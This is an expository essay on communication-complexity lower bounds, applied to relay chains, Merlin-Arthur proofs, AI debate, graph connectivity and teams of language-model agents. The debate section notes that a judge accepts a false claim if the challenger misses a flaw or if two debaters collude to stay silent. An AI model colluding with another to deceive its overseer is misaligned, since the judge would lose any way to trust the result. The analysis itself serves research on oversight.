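For an error probability of 0.1, h₂(δ) is 0.469, so Alice's message about a 1,024-bit table must be at least about 544 bits long. Even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time, it must be at least about 84 bits. Shared random bits don't lower these bounds, because the proof still holds when everyone knows them. Bob wants only one bit of the table, but Alice doesn't know which, so her message must let him recover any of the 1,024 bits with roughly equal accuracy.

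Alice can use the permitted error by sending a random 820 of the entries and letting Bob guess if the one he needs is missing, which makes him wrong about one time in ten. She can send fewer bits if they agree beforehand on a list of tables and she sends the index of one that matches hers in nine places out of ten. Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that for long tables this takes close to (1 − h₂(δ))K bits, so the formula is nearly exact.

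*On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* (2011) sketches another proof using an error-correcting code, which is a set of tables, any two of which differ in many places. If Alice sends the same message for two of these tables, Bob gives the same answers for both, so he is wrong about one of them wherever they differ. To keep errors rare, Alice needs nearly as many messages as there are tables in the code.

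### When a chain may sometimes err

INDEX also gives bounds for other questions. *One-way communication complexity and the Neciporuk lower bound on formula size* derives such bounds from the VC-dimension of a yes-or-no question. At a given cut, this is the largest d for which some set of d possible continuations of the file can receive all 2^d patterns of answers, depending on the part already read. Each pattern acts as a table of d bits, and the actual continuation acts as Bob's position. The note must therefore hold at least (1 − h₂(δ))d bits, even if they are quantum bits.

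At the last cut in the invoice example, one number is still unread. For any choice of 499 invoice numbers, the chain may have read any subset of them, plus enough others to make up the count, so d is at least 499. If an error of 0.1 is allowed, the note needs at least 265 bits. This bound is far below the 995 bits needed by a chain that never errs, but it still grows in proportion to the number of invoices.

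Other questions need a much shorter note if the chain is allowed a small chance of error. Suppose the chain must decide whether two calendars, read one after the other, are identical. There are 2^1000 residual functions at the middle cut, so a chain that never errs needs a 1,000-bit note. But only one continuation can match the first calendar, so the VC-dimension is only 1. The 20 random parities that the two assistants used earlier would serve as the note, with an error probability of about one in a million.

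The required note length can exceed the VC-dimension by any factor, so the VC-dimension is most useful for showing that a note must be long. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* uses INDEX directly for the same purpose. In that paper, the early constraints encode Alice's table, and the few that Bob adds at the end make the answer depend on one entry.

### Reading the file again

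Suppose the last assistant can hand a note back to the first, so that the chain reads the file p times. Then p notes cross the middle cut going forward and p − 1 cross it going back, so at most (2p − 1)B bits cross in total. The bound (2p − 1)B must be at least the communication complexity of the question minus one bit, by the simulation argument. The one bit is subtracted because only the last assistant has to know the answer.

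For INDEX with the question at the end, a second pass helps greatly. The first pass need not carry any information. The last assistant reads the question and sends the requested position back to the start, and 10-bit notes are then enough for the second pass.

Extra passes help much less with disjointness. If the chain reads one 1,000-slot calendar and then the other in each of p passes, and must never err, then (2p − 1)B must be at least 1,000, so B must be at least 334 bits for two passes and 53 for ten. Allowing small errors lowers the required total from 1,000 bits to about 483, but p × B must still grow at least in proportion to the number of slots.

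A simple plan comes within a factor of two of the bound for ten passes. In each pass, the first half of the chain copies a new tenth of the first calendar into the note, and the second half checks it against the other calendar. One more bit records whether a shared slot has been found, so the notes need 101 bits. Duplicate detection is no easier, because the file could list one person's free slots and then the other's, so that any slot appearing twice is one they share.

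For some questions, the order of speaking determines how many bits must be sent. In pointer chasing, Alice and Bob each hold a list of n entries, and each entry names a position in the other's list. They start at the first position in Alice's list, follow k pointers, and want to know whether the last position they reach is odd or even. If Alice starts and they exchange k messages, about k log₂ n bits are enough. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves that with only k − 1 messages they need at least order n/k + k bits. A chain that reads both lists six times can therefore follow 11 pointers through lists of a million entries with notes of about 20 bits, but with five passes the length of the notes must grow in proportion to n.

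### Notes that fade

So far, every note has arrived intact. Noisy lines create a further problem for long chains, one that we can't see by looking at one cut at a time. Suppose 16 workers sit in a row, and each line between neighbors flips one bit in ten at random. A bit that crosses each of the 15 lines once is correct at the far end only about 52% of the time.

Xu and Raginsky analyse this with a strengthened data processing inequality. Each channel has a constant η, the largest fraction of the information in its input that can survive in its output. For a line that flips bits with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)², or 0.64 here. After 15 lines, at most 0.64^15 of the original bit of information is left, or about a thousandth. The workers can counter this by repeating the bit, though this takes more time. If each sends nine copies and the next takes the majority, the chance of an error over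 the whole row falls to about 1.3%.

To find out how much time a network needs, Xu and Raginsky sort its workers into layers by their distance from one worker at the end of the longest route. Each layer can exchange messages only with the layers next to it, so the network behaves like a chain of n layers, where n − 1 is its diameter. Information from the first layer must survive every cut between layers to reach the last. Nothing can arrive in n − 2 steps or fewer. After T steps, where T is larger than that, the information the last layer's estimate has gained about the answer is at most

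H(W₁ | W₂, …, W_n) · (1 − (1 − η)^(T − n + 2))^(n − 1).

W_i is what layer i holds at the start. Each layer has a constant for all the lines into it taken together, and η is the largest of these. For long enough chains, a related bound puts the computation time above 2 + (n − 3)/(2η) steps, so it grows at least in proportion to the diameter, and faster when the lines are noisier.

For example, suppose 500 workers in a row each hold one random bit, and all of them must learn whether the number of ones is odd or even, with an error of at most 0.1. Over perfect lines that carry one bit per step in each direction, this takes 499 steps, because a bit must travel from one end to the other. If every line flips 30% of the bits, η is about 0.29 for a worker who listens to two neighbours, and the lower bound is more than 846 steps. The single-cut theorem gives a lower bound of only four steps, because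 it covers only the time to cross one line.

### Ten-minute shifts

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment that Ought ran between September and November 2018, based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris's. Human programmers worked in a chain on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a short program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

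The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of about 72 minutes per problem, but the time was spread unevenly across problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes, so some chains may have ended too soon. They think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

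The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still in the code at the end. Every later player received the faulty line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to label their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

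These results do not measure how long a note has to be. The experiment put no limit on the length of the notes, and every player could read the whole problem. A player with unlimited time could have ignored the notes and solved the problem alone, so the cut-set bound for these relays is zero. The players lacked time to read and think, which the bounds do not count.

The relay suggests that long notes have a drawback of their own when turns are short, but the evidence is weak because so few problems were solved. Goldhaber later wrote that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question, because the low success rate could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. A test of note size would have to give each player a different part of the input and vary the number of bits they could pass on.

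## Does checking an answer need fewer bits than finding it?

Two assistants who each hold a 1,000-slot calendar need 1,001 bits to find out, without error, whether they share a free slot. Suppose a helper who has seen both calendars tells them the answer. If they don't trust the helper, how many bits do they need to check it?

Whether checking needs fewer bits depends on the answer. If the helper claims that a certain slot suits both people, naming it takes 10 bits and each assistant can confirm that it is free with one more, for a total of 12. If the helper claims that no slot suits them both, it has no slot to name. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi call set disjointness the "quintessential hard-to-find but easy-to-recognize problem" of the field, but the answer is easy to recognise only when there is a shared slot.

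### Certificates

A certificate is a message that convinces the assistants of a true claim and could never convince them of a false one. The nondeterministic communication complexity of a claim is the fewest bits that are always enough to prove it when it is true, counting both the certificate and the messages the assistants then exchange. For now, the assistants use no randomness.

The certificate and the conversation after it together form one transcript. As in an ordinary protocol, if the assistants accept two pairs of calendars with the same transcript, they also accept a mixed pair, made of the first assistant's calendar from one pair and the second assistant's calendar from the other. A dishonest helper could therefore use the same certificate to get the mixed pair accepted.

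The earlier fooling set has 2^1000 pairs of calendars with no shared free slot. Swapping one person's calendar between any two of these pairs creates a shared free slot in at least one of the resulting pairs. Each original pair therefore needs its own transcript, so a proof that no slot suits both people takes at least 1,000 bits. A helper who knows both calendars can save the assistants at most one bit.

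The same argument shows that proving a slot is shared takes at least 10 bits. In 1,000 of the possible cases, each person is free in only one slot, and it is the same slot for both. Combining one person's availability from one of these cases with the other person's from another leaves no shared slot, so each case needs a different transcript.

Comparing calendars for equality has a similar asymmetry. A helper can prove that two calendars differ by pointing to one slot, but proving that they are identical takes 1,000 bits under fixed rules. With shared coins, checking that they are identical takes few bits even without a helper. Shared coins alone are not enough to do this for disjointness, but shared coins and a helper together reduce the communication to roughly the square root of n bits.

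### A proof with a random check

In a Merlin-Arthur protocol, a helper called Merlin sees both inputs and sends a proof. Alice and Bob then toss coins, talk, and accept or reject. If the claim is true, some proof must convince them with probability at least 2/3, and if it is false, no proof may convince them with probability above 1/3. The proof's length counts towards the total number of bits. *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* explains that otherwise Merlin could send Alice a copy of Bob's input, she and Bob could check the copy with a few random parities, and every question would need only a few bits.

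Checking a few random slots wouldn't work, because the calendars may overlap in only one slot out of a million. Aaronson and Wigderson found a way to make that single slot show up almost everywhere. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017), in *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P*, give a version in which the parties can trade a shorter proof for a longer conversation. For a million slots it could run as follows:

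1. Alice and Bob each arrange their slots in 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, writing 1 for free and 0 for busy. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime just above four million, so each number takes 22 bits.
2. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 passes through the 1,000 entries of a row. Alice works out such a polynomial A_t for each row t, and Bob works out B_t. These polynomials have values at all four million points, of which the columns are only the first 1,000.
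3. Let S(i) = Σ A_t(i) · B_t(i), where the sum runs over the rows. At each column, S counts the slots that suit both people, so the calendars have no shared slot exactly when S is 0 at all 1,000 columns.
4. Merlin sends Alice a polynomial that he claims is S. Its degree is at most 1,998, so it has 1,999 coefficients and takes about 44,000 bits. Alice checks that it is 0 at every column.
5. Alice and Bob pick a random point r. Bob sends the values of his 1,000 polynomials at r, which takes 22,000 bits. Alice computes S(r) and compares it with the value of Merlin's polynomial at r.

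If the calendars share a slot, the real S fails step 4, so Merlin has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,998 agree at no more than 1,998 points, so his false proof passes step 5 less than once in 2,000 times. He must commit to it before Alice and Bob pick r, or he could construct a polynomial that passes both tests.

The total is about 66,000 bits, compared with the roughly 483,000 the assistants would need without Merlin. For 1,000 slots the method is useless. With 40 rows of 25 slots and a prime just above 4,000, it takes 1,068 bits, more than sending the whole calendar. A smaller prime reduces this to 623 bits, but then a false proof may pass almost half the time.

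Alice can also use the same proof to tell whether the number of shared slots is even, by adding up the values of Merlin's polynomial over the columns. Without Merlin, answering that question takes at least about n/2 bits, even on typical calendars. The answers to both questions are easy to check because the number of shared slots is a sum of simple products, one for each slot. Most questions have no such structure, and a counting argument shows that almost all yes-or-no questions about two n-bit inputs need order n bits even with Merlin's help.

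### Why the square root?

With T rows, Merlin sends order (n log n)/T bits and Bob sends order T log n. Choosing T ≈ √n makes the two about equal, for a total of order √n log n bits. Klauck had already proved in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* that order √n bits are necessary.

Replacing Merlin's proof with a random guess shows where the square root comes from. *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* applies this technique to quantum proofs. Suppose the proof has a bits and the conversation has c. Alice and Bob first repeat the conversation order a times with fresh coins but the same proof, which makes the chance of accepting a false proof much smaller than 2^(−a). Then they guess the proof at random instead of getting it from Merlin. They guess right with probability at least 2^(−a), so they accept calendars with no shared slot far more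 often than calendars with one. By Razborov's inequality, which gave the order n bound for protocols with coins, the repeated conversation must then have at least order n bits. So a × c must be at least order n, and a + c must be at least order √n.

Only logarithmic factors remain in doubt. *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2018) raised the question of whether the figure is order √n or order √(n log n). *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product* (2018) gave a protocol that uses order √(n log n log log n) bits.

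Alice and Bob need far fewer bits if they can question Merlin after seeing his proof. One random challenge and a reply reduce the total to order n^(1/3) log n, and many rounds of questions reduce it to order log n log log n.

### Two helpers who disagree

The polynomials are unnecessary if a second helper argues the opposite. One helper claims that the calendars have no shared slot, and the other, the challenger, tries to name one. A judge asks each assistant about only that slot. This takes 12 bits for 1,000 slots and 22 for a million, whichever helper is right. If the challenger names no slot, or names one that is busy, the judge concludes that the calendars have no shared slot.

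In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose this kind of contest as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for any particular setting.

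Their paper also shows how a debate can settle a count, using prime numbers as the example. In the calendar problem, one debater states how many slots suit both people and how many of these fall in the first half of the calendar. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single slot, which the judge looks up. The whole debate takes fewer than 100 bits. The judge hears only one line of argument, whereas HCH, a recursive scheme that a later section covers, would have to work through the whole tree of subquestions.

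*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the bits that the judge reads, however much the debaters write. Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that gate and three more to check it. For the calendar question, about 2,000 gates are enough, so the judge reads 14 bits.

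The judge must also read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ positions they could possibly read, and these must include every input bit. A judge who chooses randomly and errs up to a third of the time can lower this minimum by at most three bits.

For a million-bit input, the lower limit is about 20 bits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit grows with the circuit, reaching 43 bits for a trillion gates. They conclude that about 20 bits are enough regardless of how complex the problem is, but these limits don't establish that in general. Even 43 bits is tiny, though, and it is hard to prove that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum. A proof that a problem whose solutions are easy to check requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also improve on the best known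 lower bounds for circuit size.

The table compares the ways of establishing that two calendars have no shared free slot.

| Method | 1,000 slots | A million slots | How the team could accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper, no coins | 1,001 | 1,000,001 | It can't |
| No helper, coins | about 483 | about 483,000 | Unlucky coins |
| One helper, no coins | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | It can't |
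| One helper, coins | 1,068 | about 66,000 | Unlucky coins |
| Two opposed helpers | 12 | 22 | The challenger misses the shared slot or keeps quiet about it |

### One pixel

Christiano has described playing three rounds of a similar game with pictures, an idea he credits to Geoffrey Irving. Two debaters can see an image and the judge can't. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend that with a simpler claim, that two lines meet at a certain angle. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

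Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. In their example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues this way until they disagree about a single pixel. A debater who could disprove a false claim by revealing a pixel but doesn't has in effect conceded it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they had played only informally.

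The pixel is the only thing the judge learns that can't be a lie. The sentences also cross the cut to the judge, usually with many more bits than the pixel, but the judge can't trust them any more than Merlin's proof. If nobody can reveal the disputed fact, the method fails. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

They also ran an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge and a search program playing both debaters. In each debate, the judge saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. When given randomly chosen pixels instead, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time with six and 85.2% with four. In these debates, the liar had to commit to a false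 digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank space where the 8 would have a stroke, but the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so they could not use this short certificate.

Researchers later ran debates between language models about stories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews this work. Much of it used a reading test where the judge sees only short, verified quotations from a text that the debaters have read in full. In one such study, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. When the judge could see everything, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge model the question directly. The benefit in these experiments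 seems to have come from choosing which few bits to show the judge, with little sign that debate helped the judge reason.

### Who reads both calendars?

Merlin and the debaters know both calendars before any bits are counted, but nobody in the two offices does. A worker in the first office who plays Merlin has to learn enough about the second office's calendar to know the answer, and those bits cross the cut between the offices. The simulation argument applies to this helper as to any other worker, so the total across that cut is no smaller than before. The saving is at the cut between the judge and everyone else, which can matter a lot if the judge is a busy person and the workers are cheap machines with a fast line between them.

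The offices cannot avoid this communication by each writing a long document about its own calendar that lets a judge test the pair by reading a few random bits. Abboud and colleagues credit Omer Reingold with a short proof of this. If such documents existed, the two offices could act as the judge themselves by sending each other only the bits the judge would read. They would then settle disjointness with far fewer than order n bits, which no protocol can do. Documents that can be checked this way therefore have to be written by someone who has seen both calendars.

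A debate between two opposed helpers takes far fewer bits than a proof from Merlin, but the judge has to rely on one of the helpers. An incompetent Merlin may fail to prove a true claim, but even the cleverest Merlin can rarely get a false one accepted. In a debate, a false claim stands unless the challenger finds the flaw and points it out. Suppose the challenger has time to compare only 900 of the 1,000 slots. If the calendars share exactly one slot, equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the challenger misses it one time in ten, and the judge then accepts the false claim. The judge also accepts a false claim if the two helpers have agreed to keep quiet about the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether a judge can manage with so few bits when the debaters' computing power is limited.

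## Which kinds of thinking provably need heavy communication?

The bounds so far concern calendars, tables and votes. Applying them to ordinary mental work, such as comparing documents, requires showing that the work contains one of these problems as a special case. The usual tool is a reduction, which turns every input of a known problem into an input of the new task with the same answer. If a team could do the new task with few crossing bits, it could use the reduction to solve the known problem with equally few.

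### Contradictions between two reports

Suppose two inspectors have written long reports on the same factory. One reader has the first report, another has the second, and they must find out whether the reports contradict each other. To see how many bits they need, start with the two 1,000-slot calendars and number the factory's valves from 1 to 1,000. Alice and Bob now write the reports themselves:

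1. For each slot in which Alice is free, she writes that the valve with that number was open at noon. She leaves out the other valves.
2. For each slot in which Bob is free, he writes that the valve with that number was shut at noon. He also leaves out the rest.

The reports contradict each other exactly when Alice and Bob share a free slot. Alice and Bob can write them without communicating, so readers who determine whether the reports contradict each other also answer the calendar question. The readers therefore need to exchange 1,001 bits if they must never err, and about 483 if they may err very rarely.

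The reduction has to turn the known problem into the new task. If we showed instead that the readers could find contradictions by solving set disjointness, we would only prove that their task is no harder than disjointness.

Real contradictions are often indirect, as when one inspector reports an open valve that would have drained a tank the other inspector found full. This doesn't weaken the bound, because readers who can handle every pair of reports can also handle the simple pairs, where any contradiction is direct. But as with the calendars, the bound does not apply to readers who only see easier inputs, such as reports that clash in many places.

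The number of bits depends on how many claims could clash, and can be small in practice. At 17 bits per token, 483 bits fit into 29 tokens. The bound rules out a total of 500 tokens, or 8,500 bits, only when there are more than about 17,600 claims to compare.

### Counting, maxima and matching lists

Suppose two offices each have a list of customers who complained this month and the amount each customer claimed. To find the total number of complaints, one office sends the other the length of its list, which takes 10 bits for a list of up to 1,000 names. To find the largest claim, it sends the largest claim on its own list. Both tasks need little communication because a single number summarises everything the other office needs from the list.

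Small changes to the question make heavy communication necessary. Suppose the offices want to know how many different customers complained. If no list repeats a name, this number equals the combined length of the lists minus the number of shared names. The offices could therefore use the exact answer to work out whether the lists share a name, which is the disjointness problem. They may also want to know the most complaints that any one customer made. For the same lists, the answer is 2 if they share a name and 1 otherwise. Even an estimate accurate to within 30% would distinguish 1 from 2, so approximation doesn't help here.

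Approximation does reduce the communication needed to count the different customers who complained. If the company has a million customers, the offices can use shared random bits to pick 738 of them. The first office sends one bit for each, showing whether that customer is on its list, and the second works out what fraction of the 738 are on at least one list. By Hoeffding's inequality, this gives the total to within 50,000 with a probability of at least 95%. An exact count can require about 483,000 bits.

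Finding out whether two lists share even one name takes a lot of communication, but checking whether they are identical takes only 21 bits, using the same check as for calendars.

### Do the links join up?

Detectives and auditors often need to know whether separate records are connected. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a register of ownership links among the same 1,000 companies, and they want to know whether their combined links connect all the companies into one network. This is graph connectivity with the edges divided between two parties.

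Alice only needs to send how her links group the companies, not the links themselves. There are about 2^6,403 ways to divide 1,000 companies into groups, so 6,403 bits are enough. If she sends the only message and Bob must never err, she can't use fewer, because every grouping leaves a different residual function. If grouping P puts companies X and Y together and grouping Q separates them, Bob's links could join everything in X's group under Q, and separately join all the other companies. The companies then form one network under P but two under Q.

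Conversation saves at most a constant factor. Hajnal, Maass and Turán proved in 1988 that parties who never err need order N log N bits for N companies. *Connectivity Lower Bounds in Broadcast Congested Clique* (2019) points out that their hard networks stay hard however the links are divided into equal halves, so a manager can't avoid this much communication by sorting the files differently.

If small errors are acceptable, a reduction from disjointness gives a lower bound of order N. The network has two linked hub companies and one more company for each calendar slot. Alice links a slot's company to the first hub if she is busy then, and Bob links it to the second hub if he is busy then. A slot's company has no links exactly when both people are free, so the network is connected exactly when they share no free slot. For 1,002 companies, deciding whether the network is connected requires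 about 483 bits.

The gap between the N and N log N bounds remained open for decades. *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity* (Zhang, 2026) narrows it with two lower bounds. If the permitted chance of error is ε, the parties need at least order N log(1/ε) bits, a bound that stops growing at order N log N. If the chance of error is fixed but the parties can exchange only r messages, they need at least order (N/r) log N bits. It is still unknown whether order N bits are enough when the chance of error is fixed and the parties can exchange many messages.

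Zhang shows that order N log N bits are also necessary and sufficient for a helper who has seen every link to prove that the network is connected. In the hardest cases, each person's links pair off the companies, and the two sets of links together form a single ring. With n = N/2, there are n!(n − 1)! such cases, or roughly 2^(2n log n). Zhang shows that any rectangle containing only single rings holds at most about 2^((2 − c)n log n) of them, for some positive constant c. The helper therefore needs at least about 2^(cn log n) different certificates. Proving that the network is *not* connected takes only about N bits, because the helper can name the companies on one side of the gap, and Alice and Bob can each confirm that they have no link across it.

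The bound a reduction gives can depend on the problem it starts from. If the parties can send quantum messages, disjointness needs only order √n communication, so the reduction above gives a lower bound of only order √N. *New bounds on the classical and quantum communication complexity* (2012) starts from the problem of deciding whether the number of shared free slots is even. This problem stays hard with quantum messages, so the paper obtains a lower bound of order N.

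The total communication rises with the number of registers, k. In the hard case of Phillips and colleagues, the companies form two dense groups, and one register may or may not contain a single link between them. A coordinator can easily work out the two groups but must still query every register about the link, because its importance can't be recognised from one register alone. This gives a lower bound of order Nk/(log k)² bits. More registers can still save time. If the links are spread among the registers at random and every pair of registers has a direct line, *Fast Distributed Algorithms for Connectivity and MST in Large Graphs* (2015) puts the time at order N/k rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

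### What a team of transformers gains by talking

The two-party model does not count thinking time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ask how much time a team of language models can save by communicating. Their agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each of w agents gets an equal share of the N input tokens. In each step, an agent writes a token for its own use, sends one to another agent or to all of them, or receives one. A manager agent gives the answer.

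To prove limits on time, they have to limit what an agent can do in one step. They assume that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and of attention heads, the parts that look up earlier tokens, and that each head reads just one position at a time. They then measure three quantities:

- Size is the total number of steps that all the agents take.
- Depth is the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. It stands for elapsed time.
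- The communication budget is the number of steps in which an agent sends a token. A broadcast counts once, however many agents receive it.

The budget counts one-token messages, not bits. Since the vocabulary may grow with the input, one token can hold order log N bits.

One agent can imitate a whole team by taking each member's turn, so a team never reduces the size by more than a constant factor. At most, it can spread the same steps over w agents, and even that requires communication that grows with the input. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if a constant number of messages is enough for every team size up to N, a single agent can do the task in a constant number of steps. Their proof uses a team so large that each agent has only one token, and therefore only a fixed amount of thinking to do. A single transformer with more layers can do all of this thinking at once as it reads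 the input, then replay the few messages one by one.

This leaves three possibilities, and each has a natural example.

| Task | Messages | Time for a team | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | constant |
| State tracking | order w | at most order N/w + log w | order N |
| k-hop reasoning | order k | order k | order k |

In recall, the agents look up a key in a list divided among them, and whoever finds it sends the value to the manager. This takes little communication because every agent knows the key from the start, unlike in the INDEX problem, and because agents that don't find the key send nothing. If they had to report "not found", as the workers did in the experiments, the number of messages would grow with the size of the team.

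State tracking means following a sequence of changes, such as rearrangements of five balls in five bins. Any series of rearrangements has the same effect as a single one, and there are only 120 of those, so 7 bits can describe the effect of the whole series. When the sequence is split among agents, each agent works out the effect of its own share, and the agents then combine their results in pairs. With 1,024 changes and 32 agents, this takes about 32 steps and five rounds of combining, instead of about 1,024 steps. Each agent must send at least one message, since any share can change the answer.

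The same task requires much more communication if two agents hold alternate changes instead of consecutive ones. Neither agent can then combine its own changes, so the two must exchange on the order of k bits for k changes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use this fact to prove their bound for k-hop reasoning, in which agents answer questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" from facts divided among them. The manager broadcasts one lookup at a time, and the agent that has the fact replies. A team is no faster than one agent, which also has to look up k facts in order.

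They call a budget of order k messages optimal, but they prove only that order k *bits* are needed. A token can hold order log(N + k) bits, so the proof implies a minimum of only order k/log(N + k) messages. They account for this factor in their time bound.

### Testing the three patterns

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran these schemes mainly with two Llama models from 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, eight agents each received the whole input and voted on the answer. The main tests used 100 runs per setting:

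- For recall, the lists had 16 to 2,048 pairs of keys and values. The two methods did about equally well on lists of 64 to 512 pairs, and dividing the list gained an edge on longer ones. In a separate test with a sentence hidden in a long text, voting became less accurate as the text grew, while the divided team stayed steady.
- For state tracking, the agents had to say whether strings of 16 to 512 bits contained an even number of ones. Combining results in a tree was the most accurate method, especially for long strings. Elapsed time fell as communication rose, until the models began to waste tokens by repeating their instructions.
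- For k-hop reasoning, the questions had 4 to 20 hops and the agents had 100, 200 or 500 facts, with 20 facts per worker. Step-by-step lookup generally beat voting, by more as the hops increased, though voting sometimes won at four hops. Elapsed time rose with the number of hops, as the theory predicts.

The researchers fixed in advance who would send what to whom, so the experiments show that models can carry out good schemes, but not that models can find them.

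The bounds also don't account for errors that accumulate across calls. Suppose a tree checks 256 bits by giving a model four results at a time, which takes 85 calls. If each call is wrong 1% of the time, a formula from the paper gives a 41% chance of a wrong final answer. At 0.1% per call, the chance is still about 8%.

Adding voters can't replace communication. If each voter can reason for only order log N steps, the number of voters needed to decide parity without error grows almost exponentially with N. Every voter sees the whole input, so the difficulty comes from the limit on reasoning steps, not from any need to pass bits between voters.

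### When agreement is the task

Sometimes the parties want their opinions to agree. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, as such a task. N agents, some of them human, each estimate M objectives, and with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective must end up within ε of one another.

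Nayebi proves that for some objectives, the agents must exchange at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), gives the construction. The agents start with the same beliefs, each receives random numbers, and an objective is a scaled sum of such numbers. Two agents can agree on the sum to within ε only if they exchange order log(1/ε) bits about the numbers they hold. If the objectives depend on unrelated numbers, the bits exchanged for one objective don't help with another, which gives the factor of M.

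The factor of N² is less secure, because Nayebi adds up the two-agent bound over all pairs of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. If each agent holds one number, they can all send rounded versions to a coordinator, who sends back the total. This takes order N log(1/ε) bits for each objective. Communication of order N² would be necessary only in a problem where each pair has to reach agreement separately.

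The factor of M alone does not make agreement impractical. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, M log₂(1/ε) is about 6,600 bits, or some 400 tokens, though the theorem doesn't fix the constant. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi argues that the number of values is the main obstacle, and concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. The paper's example is a separate objective for every state of the world, and there can be exponentially many states. The conclusion depends on values being that numerous and unrelated, because if a few principles settle most cases, the agents can exchange those principles instead.

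Agreeing on a single question can take surprisingly little communication. Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs can agree to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, after order 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. They can agree without sharing everything they know, so pooling their knowledge might have given a better estimate.

### Insight, analogy and theory-building

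The table sorts these tasks by what the proofs support. "Expensive" means communication grows at least linearly with the number of items, hops or objectives.

| Group | Task | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Provably cheap | Total or largest of n numbers | order log n bits, for numbers up to about n |
| | Recall with a known key | one value |
| | State tracking, with consecutive shares | a fixed number of bits from each agent |
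| Provably expensive | Contradiction between reports with n comparable claims | about 0.4827n bits, with rare errors |
| | Do two lists share a name, out of n possible? | the same |
| | Most mentions of any one name | at least about 0.4827n bits, even for a 30% estimate |
| | Connectivity of N items | at least order N bits; order N log N without errors |
| | k-hop reasoning | at least order k bits |
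| | Agreement on M unrelated objectives | at least order M log(1/ε) bits |
| Cheap only with approximation or rare errors | Are two documents identical? | 21 bits, for an error of one in a million |
| | Number of different names on two lists | 738 bits, to within 5% of all possible names |
| | Agreement on one estimate | order 1/(δε²) messages |
| No proof known | Insight, analogy, theory-building | unknown |

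Analogy shows why the last group is hard to settle, because two reasonable definitions of it lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose Alice and Bob each know a system of parts and relations. Under the first definition, the two systems are perfectly analogous if they have the same structure under different names. The two-party model counts only communication, not computation, so Alice and Bob can each rewrite their system in a standard form that doesn't depend on the names. They then check whether the two forms are identical, which takes 21 bits. Under the second definition, the systems are analogous if they share any pattern from a list of 1,000. If each system can contain any selection of these patterns, checking this is the disjointness problem, which takes about 483 bits.

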